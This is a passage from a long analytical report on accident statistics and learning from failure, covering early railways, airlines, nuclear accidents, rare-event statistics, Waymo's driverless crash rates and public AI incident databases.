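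Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, give a strong reason to doubt such results. Studies of this kind often fit a model like this one:

chance of failure = α + β₁ × past successes + β₂ × past failures

If β₂ is negative, each past failure makes the next one less likely, which researchers interpret as learning. Bennett and Snyder tested the model on random data. They generated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure regardless of what had happened before, and repeated this 1,000 times. The estimated effect was significant in roughly half of the runs, when it should have been significant in about 5 per cent.

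The false result comes from the way the counts build up. Between one failure and the next, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of past successes rises. Each failure therefore happens when the success count is at its highest since the previous failure, which makes successes appear harmful in the model. But the overall failure rate doesn't rise as successes accumulate, and the model can fit both patterns only if past failures appear protective.

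Bennett and Snyder then studied American liver transplants. Using the usual model, they estimated that hospitals learned from patients who died within a day of surgery, but the estimated effect was twice as large when they replaced the real outcomes with random ones. When they looked only at the previous operation, they found that a patient was more likely to die within a day if the previous patient had done so, with a risk of about 1.8 per cent compared with an average of 1.1 per cent.

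Hospitals may still have learned something despite this result. A difficult period could cause two deaths in a row, and a test based on one or a few previous operations would miss improvements that take a year to introduce. But the result weakens the case that operators learned from failed launches, because Madsen and Desai used cumulative counts of successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder also list the airline study and the 2007 railway study among those with similar models. The airline study is less vulnerable because it counts events over only three years, which is close to the method Bennett and Snyder recommend.

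### Near misses

As accidents become rarer, operators have fewer of them to learn from. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, ask whether airlines can still keep improving. They might also learn from near misses, which are events that could easily have become accidents.

People often draw the wrong conclusion from near misses. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers count them as successes and so feel safer. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes their later research with Matthew Cronin, which found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks.

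NASA made this mistake with the space shuttle. A piece of foam insulation came off during a launch of *Atlantis* in 2002, but the mission succeeded and NASA investigated very little. The same fault destroyed *Columbia* a few months later and killed seven astronauts. This time investigators went through 30,000 documents, interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes, according to strategy+business.

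British railways had a similar problem in the 1850s. The Board of Trade's report for 1856 describes drivers who approached danger signals without preparing to stop, because the signals almost always changed before the train arrived. An inspector found that drivers everywhere ignored caution signals. At Welwyn they habitually passed one at 35 or 40 miles an hour, and managers did not object until there was an accident.

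Airlines seem to do somewhat better with recorded incidents. In Haunschild and Sullivan's data, each past incident was followed by 0.091 fewer incidents per 100,000 departures, about 5 per cent of the average. This suggests that airlines can respond to an event that killed nobody, though it is not evidence of fewer crashes.

### Inquiries or fixed rules

People have argued since the early railways about whether companies would act on what they learned from accidents. Captain Douglas Galton, who wrote the Board of Trade's report for 1856, wanted public inquiries and opposed laws requiring companies to use particular equipment. He had good evidence that managers could prevent most accidents. Of the 326 that inspectors investigated between 1853 and 1856, only about a tenth were due to chance alone. Mistakes by junior staff contributed to many others, but Galton thought that managers had often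 tolerated the habits that led to those mistakes.

He gave three reasons for opposing fixed standards. A railway was so complicated that any required system would contain dangers of its own. Engineers were improving railways every day, and a standard set by Parliament would stop some of that progress. If officials had to keep revising the rules, managers would feel less responsible for safety and nobody else would take on that responsibility.

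Galton proposed that an impartial expert should investigate every important accident in public and publish the findings quickly. Coroners already held public inquests, but only into deaths, and they knew little about running a railway. The Board's inspectors could examine the scene of an accident, but had no power to make anyone answer questions. Galton expected shareholders who knew the causes of accidents to insist on better management, because accidents cost companies money in compensation and lost business.

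Rail joints supported his case. Companies had adopted an improved joint without any law, and in 1856 inspectors did not attribute any accident to track in really poor condition. But the new joint also caused an unfamiliar kind of accident. Near Sherburn, rails joined this way expanded in the sun and buckled because workers had not packed enough ballast around them. So a law requiring the joint would have needed amending almost at once.

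The best evidence against him concerns brakes, and much of it comes from his own report. The Board sent companies a circular about inadequate brakes in 1844 and raised the matter repeatedly afterwards, but in 1856 inspectors still noted a lack of brakes in seven accidents. Galton believed most collisions would not have happened if drivers could have stopped within three or four hundred yards. Inventors had already patented brakes that one man could apply along the whole train, but only a few railways used them.

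Cost was one obstacle. Another was that companies constantly exchanged carriages, and a brake that runs the length of a train is of little use if half the carriages lack it. Each company had a reason to wait for the others, and a common rule could remove that reason in a way publicity could not. Parliament did not give the Board power to order such brakes on passenger trains until 1889, after a runaway train near Armagh in Ireland had killed about 80 people. Many companies had fitted them by then. The Armagh train had one, but it was a type that stopped working when the crew divided the train.

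Galton's argument is even harder to apply to workers' safety, because companies seldom paid for workers' deaths. In his report, he wanted safer couplings but accepted that their cost was an obstacle, and American companies kept using dangerous couplings on many of their vehicles until the law of 1893.

Modern studies of inspection give both sides some support. Gowrisankaran and colleagues cite research finding that safety inspections at randomly selected American workplaces reduced injuries without reducing sales or employment. Random selection makes this stronger evidence than any of the historical comparisons. But Gowrisankaran and colleagues also cite a study that found very small effects from mine inspections, and they report no measurable fall in severe accidents after a 2006 mine safety law. The automatic train control that American regulators ordered in 1922 was also disappointing,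 but explosions dropped sharply when the steamboat law of 1852 took effect.

Galton was probably right about inquiries, because the American freight railroads learned mainly through outside organizations. He was too optimistic about what companies would do with the findings when a remedy was expensive, depended on other companies, or mainly protected people the companies did not have to compensate.

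The effect of richer customers is harder to measure. Haunschild and Sullivan found no effect of an airline's profits on its accident and incident rate, although they cite earlier research in which less profitable airlines had more accidents. Neither result shows how much safety passengers were willing to pay for. Airlines in rich countries have much lower death rates, but those countries also have newer aircraft and stronger regulators.

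### When accidents lead to fewer accidents

These records suggest four conditions for learning from accidents. Somebody has to notice the accident, find its cause, and have a reason to pay for a remedy, and the remedy has to spread before use of the technology grows much further. The first three resemble the opportunity, ability and motivation that Kristina Dahlin and colleagues identified in a review of research on failure, which the Stockholm School of Economics summarised in *How can individuals, groups and organizations learn from failure?* (2020).

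Operators clearly have to notice accidents to learn from them, but blame can prevent this. In research quoted by Bennett and Snyder, executives thought that only 2 to 5 per cent of failures in their organisations deserved blame but that 70 to 90 per cent led to it, so many went unreported. Reporting does not guarantee improvement. British boiler explosions did not fall suddenly after owners had to report them from 1882.

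The cause of an accident is easiest to find when there is only one. Haunschild and Sullivan found that accidents with a single cause were followed by fewer accidents with that cause alone, but they found no such pattern for accidents with two or three causes. Knowing the cause is not enough to prevent more accidents. Steamboat explosions became only slightly less frequent in the first years after the Franklin Institute's findings became widely read.

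The strongest evidence is that somebody needs a reason to pay for safety. Mines near a disaster became safer, using methods their operators probably already knew, but produced considerably less as a result. Boiler insurers, who had to pay when boilers exploded, spent much of their income on inspections. The incentive may have to be large, however, because a single death at a mine brought more inspectors without significantly reducing severe accidents there.

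A remedy may spread slowly even in a willing industry. Haunschild and Sullivan report that British Airways recommended a change to Concorde's water deflectors in 1995, but Air France had not made it when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000. Delay matters more when use is growing quickly. British rail journeys grew by 6.7 per cent a year from the 1850s to about 1880. At that rate, a remedy that took twenty years to spread would reach a railway more than three and a half times as busy as when the remedy was introduced.

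Fast growth can also help if the remedy comes with new equipment. Owners replaced western steamboats so often that better pumps and gauges could spread within a few years, and explosions fell in the 1850s while traffic was still growing. Railway carriages lasted much longer and had to work with those of other companies, so better brakes could not spread as quickly through new carriages. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that how quickly equipment is replaced matters as well as how quickly an industry grows.

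## How much use it takes to know a rate, and what averages miss

As accidents become rarer, chance has a larger effect on the recorded rate. If a country has two fatal train accidents in a year instead of one, its rate doubles, even if the railway is as safe as before. Statisticians can calculate how much of this variation to expect, but their methods work less well for disasters, which may be too rare to appear in the record.

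### The Poisson model

Suppose that accidents happen independently of one another and that the true rate stays constant. If m is the expected number of accidents in some amount of use, the chance of exactly k accidents is:

P(k) = e^(−m) · m^k ÷ k!

This is the Poisson model, which Evans used for British train accidents. The count typically differs from m by about √m, so the relative error shrinks slowly as accidents accumulate. The table gives the range of true rates consistent with a given count, at the usual 95 per cent level.

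| Accidents counted | Lowest plausible rate, as a multiple of the measured rate | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.2 |

The four fatal airline accidents that ICAO counted in 2025 are therefore consistent with any rate between about 0.03 and 0.27 per million departures. There were ten in 2024, but if the true rate had been the same in both years, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in six.

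Comparing individual airlines is even harder. Barnett and Wang (2000), in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, calculated that someone who took a random American domestic jet flight every day would go about 19,000 years before dying in an accident. At that risk, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would have the equivalent of one crash without survivors every 19 years, and would more likely than not go a decade without one. Rankings of the large American airlines over three overlapping decades were therefore very unstable. A different airline came first in each decade, and each of those three ranked in the bottom half in the other two.

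The Poisson model also gives the uncertainty of a decline rate. With k₁ accidents in one period and k₂ in another, T years later, the standard error of d is approximately:

√(1/k₁ + 1/k₂) ÷ T

The 95 per cent margin is about twice this. For the steamboats, with 17 and 25 explosions in periods 31 years apart, it is two percentage points either way. Measuring d to within three points takes about 21 accidents in each period if the periods are 20 years apart, and about 340 if they are five years apart. If a young technology has had few accidents, nobody can measure its decline rate well, however carefully people record its use.

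### When there have been no accidents

A count of zero accidents rarely means that the true rate is zero, but it does put an upper limit on that rate. If each use has a small chance p of an accident, the chance of n uses without one is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). This drops to 5 per cent when np is 3.0, so a record with no accidents is unlikely if p is above 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and researchers use it when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, because the limit is twice as high if the trial would detect only half of the cases.

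In 1908 no passenger died in a train accident on the railways of Britain and Ireland, which carried about 1.5 billion passengers that year. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of fatal accidents is 3 ÷ 1.5 billion, or 1 in 500 million journeys. The rule can't be applied directly to deaths, because passengers in the same accident don't die independently. If a typical fatal accident killed four passengers, three accidents would mean twelve deaths, and the limit on a passenger's risk of death would be 1 in 125 million journeys.

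Treating each death as a separate accident also makes a year without deaths look far more remarkable than it is. At the 1897–1901 risk of 1 in 75.6 million, about 20 passengers would have died in 1908. If those deaths had been independent, the chance of having none would have been about 1 in 400 million, which would be strong evidence that the railways had become much safer. If they came from five accidents that killed four people each, the chance was about 1 in 140. With two accidents that killed ten each, it was 1 in 7. The railways had also reported no such deaths in 1901, the last year of a five-year period in which 73 passengers died. Moreover, 1908 stands out only because nobody died, whereas the rule of three is meant for periods chosen before the result is known.

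The same clustering affects any long series of deaths. Britain's 81 fatal train accidents between 1967 and 2019 killed 321 people. If the deaths had been independent, the 95 per cent margin of error on that total would be about 11 per cent either way. Allowing for clustering, the variance of the total is the sum of the squares of the number killed in each accident, and the margin rises to about 46 per cent. The 321 deaths therefore give an estimate of the death rate no more precise than about 18 independent deaths would.

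One accident can therefore change an estimate considerably. Evans (2000) had finished analysing the years 1967 to 1997 for *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline railways* when a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in October 1999. He left the analysis unchanged, to keep hindsight from influencing it, and added a postscript with higher estimates of just over one fatal accident and just under four deaths a year.

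Twenty years later, Britain had gone twelve calendar years, from 2008 to 2019, without a fatal collision, derailment or overrun. Those years alone give a rate of zero, with an upper limit of 3 ÷ 12, or 0.25 accidents a year. Evans instead fitted a trend to all 53 years of data and estimated 0.17 a year. In *Estimating transport fatality risk from past accident data*, he had compared the two approaches and preferred the long-term trend for train accidents. The trend uses far more accidents, but the estimate depends on the assumption that the rate kept falling at the same pace.

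His fitted curve implies about three fatal accidents in those twelve years, and only about a 5 per cent chance of none. For the whole period from 2008 to June 2026, it implies about four, which is close to the three or more that Britain had. The trend was therefore a better guide than the twelve years without a fatal accident, which by 2019 might have suggested that the curve was too high.

### How far a self-driving car must drive

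Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a failure, the number of failure-free miles needed for confidence C is:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they are no more deadly than human drivers. This figure follows from the rule of three. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a single death would lengthen the test.

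Measuring the death rate takes much longer than setting a limit on it. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent requires about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human rate, this takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would have to drive even farther to reach the same precision. Kalra and Paddock also describe a test of whether the cars are safer than human drivers. If the cars' true death rate were 20 per cent lower than the human rate, the test would require about 5 billion miles, and even then the cars would have only about an even chance of passing.

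These distances assume that nobody knows anything about the car except how far it has driven. A December 2025 message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a safety engineers' mailing list, calls that assumption unrealistic because no one would put a car on the road without good reason to think it safe. The writer and his colleagues instead calculated how much test driving should increase that initial confidence.

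Suppose engineers think there is a 90 per cent chance that a new car causes one death per billion miles, and a 10 per cent chance that a hidden fault raises the rate to one per 10 million. A car with the fault would complete 20 million miles without a death only about one time in seven. After 20 million safe miles, the chance that the fault exists therefore drops from 10 to 1.5 per cent, a useful result from less than a tenth of the 275 million miles. But if the engineers had started with a 50 per cent chance of a fault, it would still be 12 per cent. The conclusion depends heavily on the starting estimate, and the writer accepts that strong claims about safety remain hard to prove.

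Both methods also assume the car stays the same. After a major software update, the earlier miles are evidence about a different car, and engineers have to judge how many of them still count.

### Curves of frequency against number killed

A death rate combines common small accidents with rare large ones. An F-N curve separates them by plotting, for each number N, how many accidents per year kill at least N people. London Reconnections' *Transport vs other catastrophic risks* explains that both axes are usually logarithmic, because frequencies and death tolls vary so widely, and that a lower curve means a safer activity. The curve can only fall or stay level as N increases. The sum of its heights at N = 1, 2, 3 and so on is the total number of deaths per year.

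*Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, from Britain's safety regulator HSE, gives such curves for road, rail and air accidents from 1967 to 2001. Evans's later counts are enough to build two railway curves for 1967 to 2019. The last column applies the pattern of severity in train accidents to his estimate of 0.174 accidents a year.

| People killed | Collisions, derailments and overruns | Collisions with road vehicles | Years between train accidents of this size, at the 2019 rate |
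|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 81 | 196 | 5.7 |
| 2 or more | 44 | 38 | 11 |
| 5 or more | 18 | 5 | 26 |
| 10 or more | 5 | 2 | 93 |
| 30 or more | 3 | 0 | 155 |

The two kinds of accident caused similar numbers of deaths, 321 and 273. The curves cross because collisions with road vehicles were more than twice as common but usually killed one person, while train accidents were more likely to kill several. A railway that looked only at total deaths would treat the two problems as about the same size, although they call for different precautions and emergency plans.

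An F-N curve is least certain at its right-hand end, which shows the deadliest accidents. None of the 81 train accidents killed 50 or more people, so by the rule of three, up to 3 ÷ 81, or 3.7 per cent, of fatal accidents could be that bad. If 3.7 per cent were, and each killed 100 people, they would add 0.64 deaths a year to Evans's estimate of 0.69. A kind of disaster absent from 53 years of records could account for almost half the true risk. Such a disaster has happened before, when the Tay Bridge collapse killed about 75 people.

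Engineers can try to fill this gap by modelling accidents that haven't happened. The British rail industry's Safety Risk Model combines accident data and expert judgement on about 130 kinds of hazardous event. For 2016 it estimated 2.3 deaths a year in train accidents, compared with 0.9 by Evans's method, and its estimates have always been higher than his. Including disasters that haven't happened may explain part of the difference, though Evans doesn't say so. In nuclear power, by contrast, statistical studies have almost universally found that engineers' models underestimate the risk of accidents, according to Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015). Specialists in this kind of modelling reply that many of the models cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant.

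### When one event outweighs all the others

An invented example shows how far an average can mislead. A technology is used the same amount every year and starts with 20 small accidents a year, each of which kills one person. The number of small accidents falls by 7 per cent a year. There is also a constant 1 per cent chance each year of a disaster that kills 1,000 people.

| | Deaths from small accidents | Expected deaths from disasters | Total expected deaths |
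|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Year 30 | 2.4 | 10 | 12.4 |

There is a 74 per cent chance that no disaster happens in those 30 years. If none does, the statistics show about 250 deaths in total and a rate falling by 7 per cent a year. The true risk has fallen by only 2.9 per cent a year and is five times the latest recorded rate. When the disaster comes, it kills four times as many people as all the earlier accidents combined. The recorded rate is accurate for small accidents but contains no information about the disaster. Thirty years without a disaster rules out only a chance above 10 per cent a year.

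Nuclear power has a somewhat similar record. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 175 accidents and estimated their costs, including property damage, evacuation, clean-up and a money value for deaths. The rate of accidents costing more than $20 million fell from the 1970s and then settled at around 0.003 per reactor per year. The median cost also fell by a factor of about 3.5 after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Yet the two worst accidents, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 together. Deaths per steamboat explosion also rose as explosions became rarer, but on a much smaller scale.

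Wheatley and colleagues found that costs after 1980 follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an accident costs more than x is:

P(cost > x) = (u ÷ x)^α

Here u is the smallest cost included, $20 million, and α is between 0.5 and 0.6. With α = 0.55, accidents that are ten times as costly are only about 3.5 times as rare. Each tenfold step up in cost therefore adds almost three times as much to the expected loss as the step before it. When α is 1 or less, these additions grow without limit, so the mean is infinite.

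Real losses have some maximum, but the mean then depends almost entirely on its size. If no accident can cost more than $200 billion, the formula gives a mean of $1.5 billion per accident. With a maximum of $2 trillion, the mean is $4.3 billion, and with $20 trillion it is $12 billion. The median is about $70 million in all three cases. Wheatley and colleagues think losses in the tens of trillions are conceivable if an accident made a city such as New York uninhabitable. We can't tell which maximum is right from decades of ordinary accidents, because they would look the same under all three.

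Wheatley and colleagues go further and argue that the largest accidents are "dragon kings", events too big even for a Pareto distribution, perhaps because damage runs out of control beyond a certain point. The evidence is modest. In the 2015 version, the four largest radiation releases stood apart from the rest with a p-value of 0.04, but only 15 releases were large enough to include. For costs, the p-values were around 0.1. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also concludes that the largest accidents are dragon kings, though its tests are weaker when applied to the top 20 events. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) found a similar pattern in a much larger collection of less serious events that could have led to accidents. Didier Sornette also co-wrote the Wheatley study, so this is not independent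 confirmation.

It is also uncertain whether the heavy tail appeared only after Three Mile Island. The 2015 version has 44 accidents above $20 million before 1980. If their costs had followed the later distribution, an average of 0.4 of them would have exceeded $100 billion, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the tail appeared later. Plants may also have reported more small accidents after 1979, which would have lowered the median cost without any change in safety. The heavy tail itself is much harder to dispute, since two accidents make up about five-sixths of the total cost.

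The forecasts reflect how little is known about such events. Wheatley and colleagues estimated that it would take 60 to 150 years for the chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima to reach 50%. Their estimate does not account for any safety improvements made since 2011.

### Whether minor accidents predict major ones

If minor accidents reliably predicted major ones, people could measure the risk of disasters without waiting for them to happen. Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, gave the best-known version of this idea in 1931. He estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many safety managers took this to mean that preventing minor accidents would prevent major ones in proportion. Later critics, including the safety engineer Fred Manuele, objected that nobody can check the ratio because Heinrich's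 original records no longer exist. They also objected that serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones.

The ratio of injuries to deaths varied on British railways. In train accidents and others beyond the passengers' control, there were 28 injuries per death in 1852–56, 27 in 1877–81 and 41 in 1897–1901. Without the Tay Bridge disaster, the 1877–81 figure would have been about 50. The ratio was steadier for American trainmen, whose death and injury rates from coupling accidents both fell by roughly 60 to 70 per cent. A man who stepped between two moving vehicles could lose a finger or be killed, so automatic couplers reduced both injuries and deaths. Minor accidents seem to be a good guide to major ones when both arise from the same act.

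The evidence from airlines is much less encouraging. In slides from 1997, published by the aviation research group NEXTOR (2019), Barnett compared the non-fatal records of the major American airlines with their passenger death risk from January 1990 to March 1996.

| Non-fatal events counted | Correlation with passenger death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Accidents and incidents | −0.21 |
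| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Airlines with more non-fatal accidents had a slightly lower death risk, whereas the correlation would be positive if non-fatal events were a good guide. Leaving out minor events should then have strengthened the correlation, but it made the comparison worse. The negative correlation could easily be chance, because there were only a few major airlines, with few fatal crashes between them. Careful airlines may also have reported more incidents. Either way, a passenger could not have used these records to choose a safer airline. Non-fatal events were misleading over time as well, since accidents on American domestic jets became more common between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s while flying became much safer.

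These results bear on a shortcut for testing self-driving cars, counting crashes instead of deaths, which the safety engineer Peter Bishop suggested in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016). Crashes are so much more common than deaths that about a million miles would be enough to show that a self-driving car crashes no more often than a human driver, and 100 cars could drive that far in a year. Bishop argued that seat belts and air bags would still keep most crashes from being fatal.

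This is reasonable for ordinary collisions, where the same mistake can dent a bumper or kill a pedestrian depending on speed and luck. Self-driving fleets have since driven far enough for such comparisons. The same reasoning doesn't work for new kinds of accident, such as the crashes caused by cyberattacks that Kalra and Paddock mention. A single attack could affect thousands of cars at once, so the crashes would not be independent, and a low rate of minor collisions would not help predict the attack.

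## Accident rates already measured for AI systems

Self-driving cars have the best accident statistics of any AI system, because crashes are easy to recognise and cars record how far they travel. For most other AI systems, public records list incidents but not how much the systems are used, so researchers have to estimate that themselves.

### Self-driving cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crash rates with an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same places. The counts in the table are calculated from its published rates and percentages, and include crashes that were another driver's fault.

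| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Three serious crashes are too few to give a precise rate. The true rate could be almost three times the measured rate, although that would still be about 85 per cent below the human rate. Waymo has now driven nearly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths, but it does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers the mileage too small.

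The difference also depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer front-to-rear collisions, which made up almost half of their injury crashes.

### Choosing the human benchmark

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Crash rates vary within a county, so it gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most.

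Police records miss many crashes, so Waymo assumes that they omit 32 per cent of injury crashes and raises the human rate to compensate. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags.

Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A self-driving car company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so the matching human figure is 3.3. Using 1.9 would understate the human rate by about 40%.

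The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it does not prove that Waymo is safer than a sober person in a new car. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, addressed the age of the cars in a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The age of the cars therefore explains very little of the gap. The effect of drunk driving is harder to measure, because nobody has good mileage figures for sober drivers alone.

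Nearly half of the miles that Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If half of all its miles were empty, dividing all its injury crashes by only the miles with a passenger would give a rate of about 1.3 per million miles. That is still 64 per cent below the human rate per vehicle-mile. It is the fairer figure for someone deciding whether to take a taxi or drive, since the trip requires the empty miles too.

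Outside researchers have found a smaller but still large advantage. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, examined 736 crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of them to the police. Driverless Waymo cars were in 64 of these reportable crashes, over about 50 million miles. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

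With 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60 to 76 per cent. The estimate also depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes were reportable. If they had counted 50 per cent more of Waymo's crashes, the reduction would have been 53 per cent instead of 68. Results also varied by city, with 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was relatively small.

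Part of the difference between the IIHS and Waymo figures comes from crash severity, since IIHS found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. An early peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covering 7.1 million miles, also found a larger reduction in injury crashes (80 per cent) than in police-reported crashes (55 per cent), according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

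### What American rules require

Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but not the miles those vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but other companies do not, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could not calculate crash rates for Cruise or Zoox even though it had their crash reports.

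*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types across all companies, which doesn't require the missing mileage. If intersection crashes fall more than other crashes, their share of the total falls too. This can show which kinds of crash a system handles well, but the mix would stay the same if a company's cars crashed ten times as often in every category.

The regulator also changed its definition of a reportable crash in June 2025. Companies previously had to report any property damage. They can now leave out a crash with no injuries and less than $1,000 of damage, unless it involved only one vehicle or their own car struck something (Waymo, 2025). Injury and airbag crashes were reportable under both rules, so they are better than total reports for comparing the periods before and after the change.

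### Growth and decline

Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, by IIHS's count, and had reached 170.7 million by the end of 2025. That makes about 121 million in 2025. In the first half of 2026 the same four areas added 92 million, a pace of 184 million a year. (The June total also includes 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which earlier totals left out.) The middles of the two periods are nine months apart:

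g = ln(184 ÷ 121) ÷ 0.75 = 0.56, or 56 per cent a year

Most of this growth happened during 2025. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives the total up to September 2025, which implies 43.7 million miles in the last quarter of 2025. Waymo drove 47.5 million miles in the same areas in the second quarter of 2026, an annual growth rate of only 17 per cent, although it was also adding miles in new cities.

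An example on Waymo's website makes it possible to estimate d for airbag crashes. It gives 34 of them in the first 71.1 million miles, a distance Waymo reached early in 2025. That leaves 46 in the next 200.2 million. The rate fell from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles, and the middle miles of the two periods were roughly fifteen months apart:

d = ln(0.48 ÷ 0.23) ÷ 1.25 = 0.59, or 59 per cent a year

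This figure could be off by 35 percentage points in either direction by chance. The human benchmark hardly changed between the two sets of miles, so easier streets do not explain the fall.

Injury crashes improved much less. Waymo had 80 per cent fewer than human drivers over almost 100 million miles up to mid-2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025), and 82 per cent fewer a year later. The raw rate can be misleading, because it fell in the latest quarter while Waymo's rate relative to human drivers was almost unchanged. Waymo had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles up to March 2026, and the June figures imply 0.53 for the next three months. The human benchmark for those three months was also about a fifth lower, at 3.2 instead of 3.9, probably because Waymo had expanded into areas where everyone crashes less often.

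Both g and d are several times higher than for any railway or airline in the earlier comparison, but they cover less than two years of one company's driving. A young fleet can grow this fast because it is small. A company can also update the software in all its cars at once, whereas a railway had to replace brakes one carriage at a time.

### Incident databases

Two public databases collect incidents involving all kinds of AI. In mid-2026 the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*).

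The sixfold difference between the two comes mostly from their methods. Volunteers send news stories to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what counts as one incident. The OECD monitor uses language models to sort news articles, and articles about the same event that appear more than four days apart can be counted as separate incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries in the OECD monitor for 2025 that matched a question about chatbots and self-harm. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

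Both databases also miss most harm. They include a harm only if somebody notices it, recognises that AI caused it, records it and tells others, and the database then picks up the report. This can happen within a day for a shocking chatbot reply in English, but nobody may ever notice that a credit-scoring system unfairly rejects people in a few postcodes. The share of harm that gets recorded therefore varies enormously by type, and it changes with journalists' interest in AI.

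Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that without a measure of use, a doubling of reported harms could mean more failures, better reporting or wider use. He treats self-driving cars as the one area where this problem largely does not exist. That overstates what the American rules provide, since they do not require companies to report mileage and only Waymo supplies it.

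Choosing a denominator for an accident rate is often harder than counting it. Nearly all of the largest American companies use software to screen job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions the software influences. For hospitals, Santoro considers three possible units: every output of an AI model, every decision a clinician makes in response to an output, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active.

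Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients, its AI systems produce 200 outputs for each patient, and clinicians make decisions in response to five of them. If ten patients are harmed, the rate is 1 in 100 per encounter, 1 in 500 per decision or 1 in 20,000 per output. If the hospital then installs software that produces twice as many outputs, and the same number of patients are harmed, the rate per output halves. Decisions are probably the best unit of the three because they are where AI affects care, but most hospital record systems do not mark them. Even an accurate rate per decision would not show that AI caused the harm. That would require a comparison with patients treated without AI.

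### Estimating exposure when nobody counts it

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to estimate trends from incomplete public data. Santoro advised on the project, so the two are not independent.

The first step is to write a precise question with four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, what event to count, and what period to cover. For chatbots and self-harm, the subjects are conversations between American users and chatbots. The exposure is a user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the event is the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or behavior, or failing to discourage them. The period is a calendar year.

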